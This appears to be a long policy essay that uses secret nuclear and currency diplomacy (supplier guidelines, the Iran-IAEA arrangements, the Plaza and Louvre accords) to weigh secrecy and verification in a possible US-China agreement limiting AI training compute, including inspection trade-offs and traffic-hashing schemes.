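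The meetings soon became known, but the rules did not. In January 1976, the seven governments exchanged letters accepting common guidelines. They would export items on an agreed list only if the buyer accepted international inspections and promised not to make nuclear explosives. They would also show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, which can produce material for bombs.

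By 1977 the group had fifteen members, and in early 1978 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, published the guidelines at the members' request. Once the text was public, many critics in developing countries objected to it. The group held no full meeting between 1978 and 1991. But the guidelines outlasted the controversy, and the group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, still uses a revised version of them.

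It is hard to tell how much the secret phase achieved. South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plutonium plant in 1976, and France backed out of a similar sale to Pakistan in 1978. Direct American pressure probably did more than the guidelines in both cases. But the secrecy did bring France into the talks, and without France, the guidelines would have left a major seller free to take the orders that others refused.

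### Iran's arrangements with the inspectors

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. On the same day, it signed a public "roadmap" with the IAEA for settling questions about its suspected past work on weapons. The roadmap mentioned two separate arrangements, one of them about the Parchin military site. The IAEA kept their texts confidential, as it does with its detailed inspection arrangements in other countries. The arrangements were therefore shallow secrets, meaning that the public knew from the first day that they existed but not what they said.

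Congress had passed a law that May requiring President Barack Obama to hand over the agreement and any side agreements. His administration replied that it did not have the IAEA's documents, and it briefed members in private on what it knew. In September, the House of Representatives voted 245 to 186 that Obama had not complied with the law.

Because the Parchin arrangement was secret, the public had to rely on leaks to learn its terms. In August, the Associated Press published what it described as a draft, under which Iranians would collect samples at the site themselves. Critics called this self-inspection. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said the procedure was technically sound, but he could not publish the text to prove it. In September, Iranian technicians took the samples without inspectors beside them. In December, the agency reported that Iran had run a coordinated weapons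 effort before the end of 2003, and its board closed the inquiry.

The arrangements achieved their immediate purpose, and opponents in Congress failed to block the wider deal. Trump withdrew from it in 2018 for many reasons, and these documents were a minor one. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, warn that political pressure for more transparency than compliance requires can undermine a whole agreement. The warning applies only partly to Parchin, because critics wanted to know who would take the samples, and anyone would need to know that to judge whether the inspection was worth having.

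### Cuts announced on television

President George H. W. Bush did almost the reverse in 1991. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, he worried about who would control thousands of Soviet short-range nuclear weapons if the country fell apart. A small group of officials secretly prepared a response within a few weeks. On 27 September, Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts.

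Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons without signing a treaty. By May 1992, the last of the Soviet short-range weapons in Ukraine had gone to Russia. But the two governments had not agreed on inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of keeping some weapons it had pledged to eliminate. Because the promises were public, the officials could make this accusation openly and quote what Russia's leaders had said.

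Bush had advantages that Kennedy lacked. Many NATO governments, especially Germany's, were glad to see the weapons go, and he faced no Soviet ultimatum that would have made the cuts look like surrender. Even so, his example weakens the claim that rivals can only exchange concessions quietly.

| Case | What leaders or officials hid | From whom | For how long | What it achieved | Effect of disclosure |
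|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles, 1962 | A promise to remove US missiles from Turkey | Congress, allies, most US officials | 26 years until full confirmation | Removal within six months | Little effect on the deal, but decades of false history |
| Nixon–Meir, 1969 | American tolerance of an undeclared Israeli bomb | Congress, most US officials, other states | About three decades, amid wide suspicion | No open declaration by Israel | Policy continued |
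| SALT I, 1972 | A clarification on old submarines and a US assurance | Congress | Two years | A clearer Soviet limit | A dispute just before a summit |
| Nuclear suppliers, 1975 | Talks and export guidelines | Buyers, the public | Almost three years | French participation and common rules | Resentment, but the rules survived |
| Iran and the IAEA, 2015 | Details of two inspection arrangements | Congress, the public | Five weeks until a draft leaked | An end to the inquiry into past work | Charges of self-inspection |
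| Bush and Gorbachev, 1991 | Only the preparations | Most officials, the public | A few weeks | Withdrawal of thousands of weapons | None, as the promises were public |

### Necessary or only convenient

The case that secrecy was necessary is strongest for Kennedy, but even there it is uncertain. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the declassified record does not establish what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused a private promise. Rusk revealed in 1987 that the president had prepared a way to make the trade in public. Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, would have asked the UN secretary-general to propose it, so that Kennedy could accept a UN request rather than a Soviet demand. Kennedy never used the plan, and the evidence for it is largely Rusk's memory. If Rusk was right, secrecy made a settlement easier for Kennedy but was not the only way to get one.

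The American ambassadors had also told Washington how Italy and Turkey might react to an open withdrawal. As Burr and Nuti relate, the ambassador in Rome thought that Italy's reaction "would probably be manageable". His colleague in Ankara saw a good case for a trade but feared that the Turks would feel sacrificed to appease an enemy. So the risk to the alliance was real, though perhaps smaller than Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin. It also faded long before the officials stopped lying, and once the missiles were gone, their silence mainly protected reputations.

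There was no apparent need to keep the SALT I clarification secret. The administration had given Congress a long list of agreed interpretations in 1972 and could have added one more. Nixon's assurance was more awkward to disclose because it gave up an option that Congress thought the country had, but that was also a reason to tell Congress. The suppliers needed secrecy to bring France into the talks, but not once they had a text. Silence was the substance of the agreement between Nixon and Meir. If Nixon had announced that he tolerated an Israeli bomb, he would have created the "established international fact" that Kissinger wanted to avoid.

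### Who has to keep the promise, and for how long

Nine people could keep Kennedy's promise about the Jupiter missiles secret because nobody else needed to know about it to carry it out. Thousands of soldiers, diplomats and NATO planners helped remove the missiles, but the submarines replacing them provided a sound military reason for the removal. Khrushchev could also see whether Kennedy had kept the promise. It was complete once the last missile came down, so no later president had to keep it.

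The Nixon–Meir understanding has lasted for more than half a century, but it requires very little of either country. Israel must not announce that it has a bomb or openly test one, and the world would notice if it did either. The United States must refrain from applying pressure, which takes no budget, law or inspectors. Even so, Israel did not rely on the original promise alone, if Entous is right that it sought a new letter from each president.

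The SALT I freeze ran for five years, the military had to plan around its limits, and Congress had to fund whatever the agreement allowed, so too many people had a professional reason to ask what the numbers meant for that to stay secret. The suppliers' guidelines had no end date and applied to every future sale of a listed item, so officials in each capital had to know them well enough to refuse licences.

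Secret promises therefore held up best when a few leaders could keep them by a single act or by staying silent, and when the other side could easily see a breach. It also helped if the leaders had an honest reason to give everyone else. Kennedy succeeded through an unusual combination of these conditions and some luck. If one of the nine had talked in November 1962, Turkey might have refused to cooperate.

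### The secrets nobody has found

These examples are all secrets that later became public. *Enemies in Agreement*, by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, but it covers only written ones. It would exclude Kennedy's promise and Nixon's understanding with Meir, along with any unwritten promise that the participants never revealed.

Because some secret promises are still unknown, the known cases could make secrecy look better or worse than it is. Suppose leaders made 20 secret promises, of which 10 held and 10 failed. If angry partners and political opponents exposed 8 of the failures, and only 2 of the successes became known, historians would conclude that four in five secret promises fail. If proud former officials instead revealed 8 of the successes in their memoirs, and people were too embarrassed to reveal more than 2 of the failures,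 historians would conclude that only one in five fails.

A government may have good reason not to complain when another breaks a secret promise to it, since complaining would reveal its own part in the secret deal. Most known cases also involve the United States, because it has released far more of its files than the Soviet Union, Israel or China. Even the American files are incomplete, and the National Security Archive notes that the final 1963 agreement between the United States and Turkey is still classified.

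These six cases therefore cannot show how often secret promises work. They are better evidence of how such promises work, because the documents record who knew, what those people told others and what they had to do. For example, the finding that a secret promise was easier to keep when nobody had to explain it to Congress holds no matter how many other secrets remain hidden.

### The closest match for AI

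A limit on private AI companies most resembles the nuclear suppliers' guidelines. The supplier governments were also trying to restrain competing companies, such as Westinghouse in the United States and Kraftwerk Union in West Germany, each of which could lose business to a less careful rival. The governments could keep their promise only through licensing rules that companies had to follow. Those rules had to last for years, and they angered countries that had no part in writing them. Pakistan fears that AI safety measures will cause similar anger.

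The Jupiter deal worked, and it concerned missiles that Kennedy's own armed forces could take down on his orders. A president cannot halt a company's training run in the same way. The company's managers would want to know under what law he was acting and whether Chinese developers had stopped too. A leader could more easily follow Kennedy's example by promising a one-time shutdown of something the state owns, such as a military computing cluster.

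The suppliers' example suggests that governments could keep early drafts of an AI limit private, but would have to publish the rules soon if they wanted companies to plan around them. The suppliers published theirs almost three years after their first London meeting. A delay that long would take up more than half of the five-year term that Finke proposes for an AI agreement.

The comparison is weakest on detecting cheating. A reactor or plutonium plant takes years to build, and its parts have to cross a border, usually under a licence, so other suppliers have several chances to notice a forbidden sale. An AI developer can exceed a training limit without shipping anything, using a building it already owns and chips it bought legally, and the other government may find out only if its inspectors are allowed to look.

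## Why central banks coordinate in private, and whether AI is similar

Kennedy hid his promise about the Jupiter missiles from allies and voters who might have objected to it. Finance ministers who agree to move a currency worry more about traders, who could profit from knowing the plan in advance. If AI companies could gain in a similar way from learning about a limit early, governments would have a reason for secrecy unrelated to embarrassment.

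### How traders use a known plan

A central bank intervenes in the currency market when it buys or sells foreign money to change an exchange rate. Frankel explains in *The Plaza Accord 30 Years Later* that traders who expect governments to push the dollar down sell dollars immediately to avoid losses. The dollar then falls before the governments have done anything, and it may fall faster than they wanted.

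Early selling can still help the governments by pushing the price in the direction they chose. A limit they promise to defend is a bigger problem, because traders can profit by pushing the price through it.

Suppose several governments announce that they will keep the dollar from falling below 146 yen by buying any dollars offered at that price. A trader borrows $10 million and sells it to them for 1,460 million yen. If the governments give up and the dollar drops to 138 yen, the trader buys the dollars back for 1,380 million yen and keeps 80 million yen. If the governments hold firm and the dollar recovers to 148 yen, the trader loses 20 million yen. Ignoring interest, the trader profits on average if the governments have more than a one in five chance of giving up. Each trader who makes the bet also forces the governments to buy more dollars, which makes them more likely to give up.

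If the limit is secret, the trader does not know whether the governments will step in at 150, at 146 or not at all. A surprise purchase that lifted the dollar to 155 would cost the trader 90 million yen. In a similar case in January 1988, central banks suddenly bought dollars together, and commercial banks that had bet on a fall had to buy dollars back at considerable cost.

Bhattacharya and Weller (1992), in *The Advantage to Hiding One's Hand*, argued that traders who know a central bank's target can profit at its expense and run its reserves down to dangerous levels. Their 1997 version models a bank that weighs its expected trading profit against keeping the exchange rate close to its target. They found that the bank should always hide how much it is buying or selling. Hiding the target helps only sometimes, and the bank does better to reveal it if hitting the target matters enough relative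 to profit.

Officials disagreed about this too. In 1985, deputies from the ten largest industrial economies reported that some of them thought credible ranges for exchange rates would steady traders' expectations. Traders who believe in a floor have a reason to buy near it. Most of the deputies thought such ranges were undesirable and impractical.

### The Plaza meeting of 1985

By early 1985 the dollar was so expensive that American manufacturers were losing sales to foreign competitors, and Congress was considering new trade barriers. The US treasury secretary, James Baker, wanted France, West Germany, Japan and Britain to help bring the dollar down. These four countries and the United States made up the Group of Five (G5).

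*Policy Cooperation*, part of the International Monetary Fund's official history, describes the preparations. Baker's deputy raised the plan with a Japanese official in Tokyo in June. In August, Baker telephoned the other ministers and asked them not to tell their central bank governors yet. In early September, American, German and British officials met secretly at Heathrow Airport to outline a public statement. President Ronald Reagan learned of the Plaza meeting only a day or two beforehand. Karl Otto Pöhl, head of the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, heard only days before, and was so angry that over breakfast two other central bankers had to talk him out of rebelling.

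The ministers and governors met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on Sunday, 22 September. They announced that "some further orderly appreciation" of the other currencies against the dollar was desirable, and that they were ready to cooperate to encourage it. They did not mention intervention, and they withheld a "nonpaper", an unofficial document that set a target of a 10 to 12 per cent fall in the dollar and allowed for up to $18 billion in dollar sales over six weeks. The public therefore knew that the governments wanted the dollar to fall, but not how far or how many dollars they were prepared to sell.

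The dollar fell about 4 per cent on the Monday. It had dropped sharply before the United States sold any dollars, according to Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz's *U.S. Foreign-Exchange-Market Intervention during the Volcker-Greenspan Era, 1981–1997* (2015). By the end of October the five governments had sold about $8 billion, less than half of what the nonpaper allowed.

Economists still disagree about how much the meeting achieved. The dollar had been falling since February, and it fell no faster in the six months after the meeting than in the six months before. Bordo and colleagues attribute a sudden drop to the announcement and most of the remaining decline to interest rates. Frankel is more positive. He and Kathryn Dominguez studied eleven major episodes of intervention between 1985 and 1991, and in ten of them the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark moved in the intended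 direction over the following month. But they found a large effect only from public reports of intervention, which changed traders' expectations. On either view, much of the effect came from publicity, although secrecy had protected the preparations.

The governments surprised the markets but did not control what followed. The Japanese official Toyoo Gyohten had expected the yen to rise by 10 to 15 per cent, according to Adnkronos' *40 Years after Plaza Accord, Japan Still at Mercy of Forex Swings* (2025). But the dollar fell from about 240 yen before the meeting to less than 130 by the end of 1987.

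### The secret ranges of 1987

In February 1987, ministers and governors met at the Louvre in Paris, this time to stop the dollar falling. They announced that they would "foster stability of exchange rates around current levels". The journalist Yoichi Funabashi revealed in *Managing the Dollar* (1988) that they had also agreed on figures for those levels.

| Exchange rate | Midpoint | Inner range (±2.5%) | Outer range (±5%) |
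|---|---|---|---|
| Marks per dollar, February 1987 | 1.825 | 1.78–1.87 | 1.73–1.92 |
| Yen per dollar, February 1987 | 153.5 | 150–157 | 146–161 |
| Yen per dollar, from April 1987 | 146 | 142–150 | 139–153 |

If a rate left the inner range, governments could choose to intervene, and they were expected to try harder as it approached the outer limit. At that limit, they had to consult each other about changing their policies. Baker had told a French official in 1985 that he liked the idea of keeping rates within bounds, as long as nobody publicly promised to defend specific ones.

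The participants later disagreed about what they had promised. The Germans in particular insisted that the ranges were not binding. On 23 March, Baker publicly denied that there were any target ranges. That day, the United States began intervening to support the dollar against the yen, and it continued for eleven consecutive trading days, spending about $3 billion. The intervention was not enough, and in early April the ministers quietly lowered the midpoint to 146 yen.

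The original yen range therefore lasted about six weeks. The mark stayed within its outer range through the summer, but the dollar fell sharply against both currencies after the stock market crash of October 1987. By the end of the year, the dollar was well below even the revised yen range.

In his earlier *Exchange Rate Policy* (1994), Frankel argued that the yen's move in April showed the advantage of secrecy, because ministers could change the range without traders seeing them give in. This is a good argument that secrecy protects ministers from a public defeat, but it doesn't show that secrecy made the range easier to hold.

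Frankel also gives an example of the opposite problem. In September 1986, Baker met the Japanese finance minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, in San Francisco without announcing it. They agreed to steady the exchange rate, then about 154 yen to the dollar, in return for more Japanese government spending. Before they published the deal in October, the yen weakened to about 162, and the Americans suspected Japan of weakening it to lock in a better rate for its exporters. Frankel concluded that such deals are hard to enforce unless the terms are explicit and public from the start.

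Outsiders had similar trouble judging the Louvre accord. In October 1987, Baker openly criticised West Germany for raising interest rates, which he considered a breach of the accord's spirit. Nobody outside the governments could check this claim against the full terms. The IMF history concludes that the German increases and Baker's remarks must have made the stock market crash worse. Another theory is that investors feared the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would raise interest rates to keep the dollar above a floor set at the Louvre, though they could only guess its level.

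### What governors discuss in Basel

Central bankers also meet in private when they have no intervention to plan. Founded in 1930, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland, provides banking services to central banks and hosts their governors every two months. According to the BIS's *The Basel Process*, the main session brings together the governors of 30 central banks, including those of the United States and China, and another 22 governors attend as observers.

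The BIS publishes the membership, chairs and general purpose of these meetings but keeps the discussions confidential, which makes them shallow secrets in Pozen's terms. Stefan Gerlach, a former BIS economist, told Swissinfo that governors can talk freely there and complain about their finance ministers without fear of a leak. Critics object that the BIS influences the rules of global finance while using legal immunities to keep its own affairs secret.

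Researchers can normally read BIS records once they are thirty years old. The BIS opened its archive voluntarily in 1997. In September 2026 it closed it to outsiders until at least mid-January while it considers how to reorganise and digitise the collections.

In early 1986, Pöhl and Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, agreed privately during a BIS meeting in Basel that each would propose an interest rate cut to his own board. Volcker feared that the dollar would plunge if the United States cut alone. On 24 February, four of the seven members of his board outvoted him and approved a unilateral cut. They reversed it after Volcker promised to seek a coordinated cut, which he had already negotiated in secret. The G5 central banks began cutting rates on 6 March.

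Volcker got the result he wanted, but his colleagues had voted without knowing about a deal that bore directly on their decision. However, he and Pöhl had promised only to make proposals, so both boards could still refuse. AI officials from rival states could likewise agree privately on what to recommend at home.

### What companies would do with advance notice

An AI limit would also give people a reason to act before it took effect. Suppose the United States and China announced that in 120 days they would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. If H100 chips run at half their peak speed, as in the earlier calculation, a company with 100,000 of them could perform about 10²⁷ operations in that time, a thousand times the ceiling. Since the draft lets people keep using existing models, every developer would have a reason to start its next run early, and perhaps to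 skip some safety tests to finish in time.

Companies would also rush to buy chips before any controls on sales took effect. Factories could not make many more chips at short notice, so the rush would mostly raise prices and favour the richest buyers. Anyone who heard about the limit early could sell shares in chipmakers before the share price fell.

Advance notice of an agreement to slow AI would probably do more harm than it would have done in 1985. Traders who sold dollars early were at least helping the ministers lower the dollar, but developers who started training early would be doing what the governments wanted to stop.

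Secrecy could reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because companies already know that governments may impose limits. Frankel thinks the dollar peaked seven months before the Plaza meeting partly because traders expected Baker to be less attached to a strong dollar than his predecessor. Similarly, a developer who took the July 2026 letter from AI employees seriously could order extra chips without knowing any government's plans.

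The G5 ministers left traders little time to react. They told the press on Saturday evening that they would meet, published their statement on Sunday and began selling dollars on Monday. Two governments could announce a temporary halt to large training runs that took effect at once, if their laws allowed it, and then debate the permanent rules in public. They would need to keep only the plan for the halt secret, and only for a few weeks. They could also publish a proposed limit that covered every run started after the day of publication, which would remove most of the gain from starting early.

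Once a limit on AI training is in force, the reason for secrecy in currency markets no longer applies to it. Governments had reason to hide the Louvre ranges for as long as they meant to defend them, because traders could bet against the ranges on any day. A developer who knows the training limit may train right up to it, but would still be complying with it. Governments would still have to hide the dates of surprise inspections, much as a central bank hides how many dollars it is about to buy.

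### Safety officials as central bankers

A central bank can keep its target range for a currency secret because it can use its own reserves to defend the range. Exporters and commercial banks don't need to know the numbers. An AI safety authority would have to work mainly by telling companies what they may not do.

Central bankers also coordinate in private when they regulate commercial banks, but they publish the resulting rules. Committees in Basel agree on international standards, which become binding in each country only after that country adopts them through its own legal process. This public rulemaking is the part of central banking most similar to setting a limit on AI.

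There is still a case for giving safety officials some of the independence that central bankers have. A president might want to relax a training limit before an election to please investors, just as presidents have pressed central banks for lower interest rates. Legislators could set a goal in public and appoint officials for fixed terms to pursue it. Those officials could settle technical questions, such as whether a new training method counts towards the limit, without asking politicians each time. They could also speak more frankly with their foreign counterparts than elected leaders can.

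The main difficulty is judging whether officials who set limits on AI are doing a good job. Anyone can compare a central bank's inflation target with published inflation figures, but AI safety has no agreed measure. A year without a disaster could mean that the officials decided well, that they were lucky, or that the limits were never needed. If they also worked in secret, the public could not judge them by their reasoning either.

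Central bankers came to see a danger in acting privately alongside politicians. In 1996, J. Alfred Broaddus, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, warned that currency operations could weaken public support for the Federal Reserve's independence. Bordo and colleagues count only three American currency interventions between 1995 and 2015, when their history was published.

Small private groups can also lose the cooperation of countries they leave out. Italy's central bank helped sell dollars after the Plaza meeting, although Italy was not invited. The G5 later settled the Louvre terms over dinner without the Italians, who flew home and refused to join the public statement. An AI limit agreed by the United States and China would need help from countries such as Taiwan, which makes advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that produce them.

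The central bank governors' regular meetings would be easier to copy than the governors' independence. American and Chinese safety officials could start meeting every two months, and invite officials from the chipmaking countries, long before anyone had agreed on a limit. They could publish the group's members and purpose.

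## How much inspectors can be shown

Even if American and Chinese safety officials met every two months, they would have only each other's word for what went on inside their data centres. Verification would require each government to admit inspectors or sensors from its main rival. Access good enough to confirm compliance with a training limit might also show the rival which military programmes use a building, how a company trains its models and where the power supply is weakest. Political scientists call this problem the transparency–security trade-off.

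Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use the trade-off to explain why states seldom limit their weapons, even though the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole story, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting the other side look. They ask why states so often refuse to do so.

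### When a deal needs no inspectors

Their model has two states. The arming state could build a new weapon, and the watching state looks for signs of it. Under a deal, the watching state makes concessions for as long as it sees no attempt to arm, and withdraws them if it catches one. Without inspectors, it has to rely on its own intelligence. Such a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

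The symbols have these meanings:

- δ (delta) is how much a state values a benefit in the next period compared with the same benefit now.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ (tau) is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt.
- k is the cost of an attempt.
- S is what the two states together gain from having a deal.
- W is what the arming state could get from a conflict once it had the weapon.
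- V is what the arming state would get if the deal collapsed before then.

The left side is the reward the arming state risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The state loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapon, or if the attempt fails and the watching state detects the attempt.

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.1, S is 1 and W − V is 6. The right side is then −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.44, and the left side is 0.09 + 0.81τ. The deal therefore needs a τ of at least 0.35 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.43, which means the watching state can miss more than half of all attempts and still deter them.

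That figure depends on how quickly cheating can succeed and how much the cheater gains. If the chance of success in each period were 15 per cent instead of 10, the required τ would rise to about 0.75. If the weapon mattered less, so that W − V was 4, a τ of 0.21 would be enough. A limit on AI training would be hard to police if a secret run took only a few months and produced a model that gave its owner a decisive lead.

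### How access can make a deal fail

Suppose the watching state's own intelligence would catch only 20 per cent of attempts. Inspectors could raise the figure, but they might also learn things that would help their government in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman therefore add a security condition to the detection condition above:

1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Wₒ is what the watching state could get from a conflict after inspections had exposed its rival. The right side is the total value the two states have to share, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. The left side is the sum of what each state could get by abandoning the deal, plus 1 for the period in which it breaks down. The watching state could attack using what its inspectors had learned, and the arming state could expel the inspectors and start building. If the left side is more than 10, no division of the benefits will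 keep both states in the deal.

Let G be how much better the watching state would do by exploiting what it had learned than by letting the deal lapse. The condition can then be rewritten as G ≤ S + k/δ − λ(W − V). With the values above, G can be at most 1 + 0.11 − 0.6, or about 0.51.

The table shows four invented levels of access to a data centre.

| Access | Chance of detection | G | Is a deal possible? |
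|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 | No, because the watching state would miss too much |
| Cameras and power meters outside | 0.35 | 0.1 | No, for the same reason |
| Supervised visits | 0.60 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Unrestricted visits | 0.95 | 0.8 | No, because the watching state would exploit what it learned |

Access also raises the detection requirement a little, because the watching state needs a larger share of the benefits to stay in the deal. For supervised visits, the requirement rises to about 0.47 if the arming state loses as much as its rival gains. If the building also housed military secrets, so that supervised visits gave a G of 0.6, no level of access in the table would allow a deal.

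If inspectors learned only whether the arming state was complying, G would be zero, and the two states could increase access until it deterred cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then always possible, provided an attempt is unlikely to succeed in any single period. But they assume that both governments know all the values in the model. In practice, a government may badly misjudge how much an inspection threatens the other side.

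### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to eliminate its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman recount that the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup.

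Iraq obstructed inspectors most often at the places where their presence was most dangerous to Saddam. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

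Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction of inspections as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This assumes that the United States wanted to remove Saddam mainly because of the weapons. There is stronger evidence for the narrower point that a state may refuse inspectors even when it is complying. If China refused to open a military data centre, American officials would not know whether it was hiding a forbidden training run or an intelligence programme that the agreement allowed.

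Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign spies and journalists could follow its progress. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so governments thought only inspectors could verify a limit on military aircraft. Allied inspectors had already shown in Germany that such inspections could work.

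Britain still opposed inspections at home. In 1932, the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level" and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The secrecy was partly meant to hide British weakness from an ally. Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that the French would learn from inspections how little that promise was worth.

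American and Soviet officials recognised the same problem. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. The two sides mostly agreed on limits that each could check by satellite. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was an exception, because the missiles it banned moved around on vehicles, so satellites could easily miss them.

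The United States initially proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors could demand the same access to American factories, including those working on stealth aircraft. They nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the inspectors could have asked to see a breakfast cereal plant.

The negotiators settled on a narrower inspection. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. Their first stages were identical, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner, CargoScan, to measure the second stage through a closed canister as each missile left the factory. Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix that this let inspectors determine whether a missile was banned without revealing the rest of its design. The Soviet side still complained later that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger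 than agreed.

Soviet leaders had changed their minds about what secrecy was protecting. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the general staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions. The politicians overruled him. Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West, so it is hard to say how much safer inspections had become and how much more willing he was to accept the risk. The episode is a reason to question both generals and AI companies when they say inspections would endanger national security.

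### Data centres compared with missiles and laboratories

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this history to AI. He combines the trade-off with a framework that Vaynman developed with the political scientist Tristan Volpe. The framework is based on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they learn more about other things in the process when the technology is widely used.

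Inspectors need close access to nuclear plants because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But these plants stand apart from most other military and industrial activity, so an inspector in one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Navies and merchants use ships everywhere, but nobody needs to go aboard to tell a battleship from a freighter. Neither case combines a need for close access with a high risk of exposing unrelated activity, and states have managed to agree on limits in both.

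The United States and the Soviet Union tried several times in the 1970s and 1980s to ban anti-satellite weapons, but the talks failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have shown what each craft was for, but they would also have exposed satellites that both armed forces depended on.

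AI in general looks a lot like the anti-satellite case. The same model can write business software or find weaknesses in a power grid, and inspectors can't tell from its code which its owner intends. Daley thinks the hardware is easier to inspect and places it somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large training cluster is an industrial plant that needs thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and a cooling system. This is a good reason to base limits on training compute. But the cluster may also serve ordinary customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

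### Why better analysis also means better spying

Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size in advance. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask about the number of chips, the connections between them, network traffic and the training work. They could also use the answers to work out how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security.

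Daley warns that the same measurements yield both evidence of compliance and valuable secrets, and that better analysis finds more of both. Even summary reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments, and records of failed chips could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and power consumption. It could also store the data and analyse them again in five years with better AI, so the inspected country has to guess what future systems will find.

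This is a serious problem, but not every improvement in analysis makes a deal harder. In the worked example, if AI tools let the watching state catch 45 per cent of attempts without any access, instead of 20 per cent, it could do without inspectors. If the tools instead helped it learn more from supervised visits, they could push G above 0.51 and end a deal that had been safe. The effect depends on whether the tools extract more from data the watching state can already collect or from data its inspectors bring home.

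The third warning is that governments cannot use instruments to determine how much certainty is enough. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests and Washington asked for seven, but neither side based its number on seismology. Opponents of the ban also correctly pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but they assumed this would be easy to do and hard to notice.

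Daley expects the three problems to reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. He recommends "filterability", meaning that the inspected country should be able to confirm for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. CargoScan did something like this for a single factory gate. Daley considers filterability unproven for frontier AI against a hostile state.

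### Power meters and sealed records

Others are more hopeful. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide inspectors' work into two tasks, checking that declared work follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. A method that does one task well can be useless for the other.

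The least intrusive check is a power meter, which records how much electricity the chips use without access to any code or data. However, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found, from a mathematical analysis and measurements on Nvidia chips, that power readings alone place only a weak limit on how much computation a cheating operator could hide. The limit becomes much tighter if the inspector can also rerun the declared work and compare the results, but that requires the operator's code and data, which are what the operator most wants to protect.

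An operator can give inspectors a sealed record of its data without showing them the data. A computer can turn any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, a changed file gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The device would send the inspector a hash of all the traffic, while the operator kept the traffic itself.

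Later, the inspector would pick some hashes at random. The operator would have to bring the matching data to a separate secure facility, where computers would check that the declared work could have produced them. The inspector would see the result but not the data. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would catch at least one false record with 96 per cent probability, and about 570 would reach the 0.43 probability needed in the worked example. If only one record in a million were false, 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one.

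An operator could also try to smuggle results out in details that the hashes don't cover, such as the timing of messages or spare fields in their headers. The device would therefore retime the messages and overwrite those fields with random numbers that both sides had helped to generate. An operator could still train a forbidden model inside the building, but it would be hard to get the model out over the cables, and guards would have to stop anyone from carrying it out on a disk.

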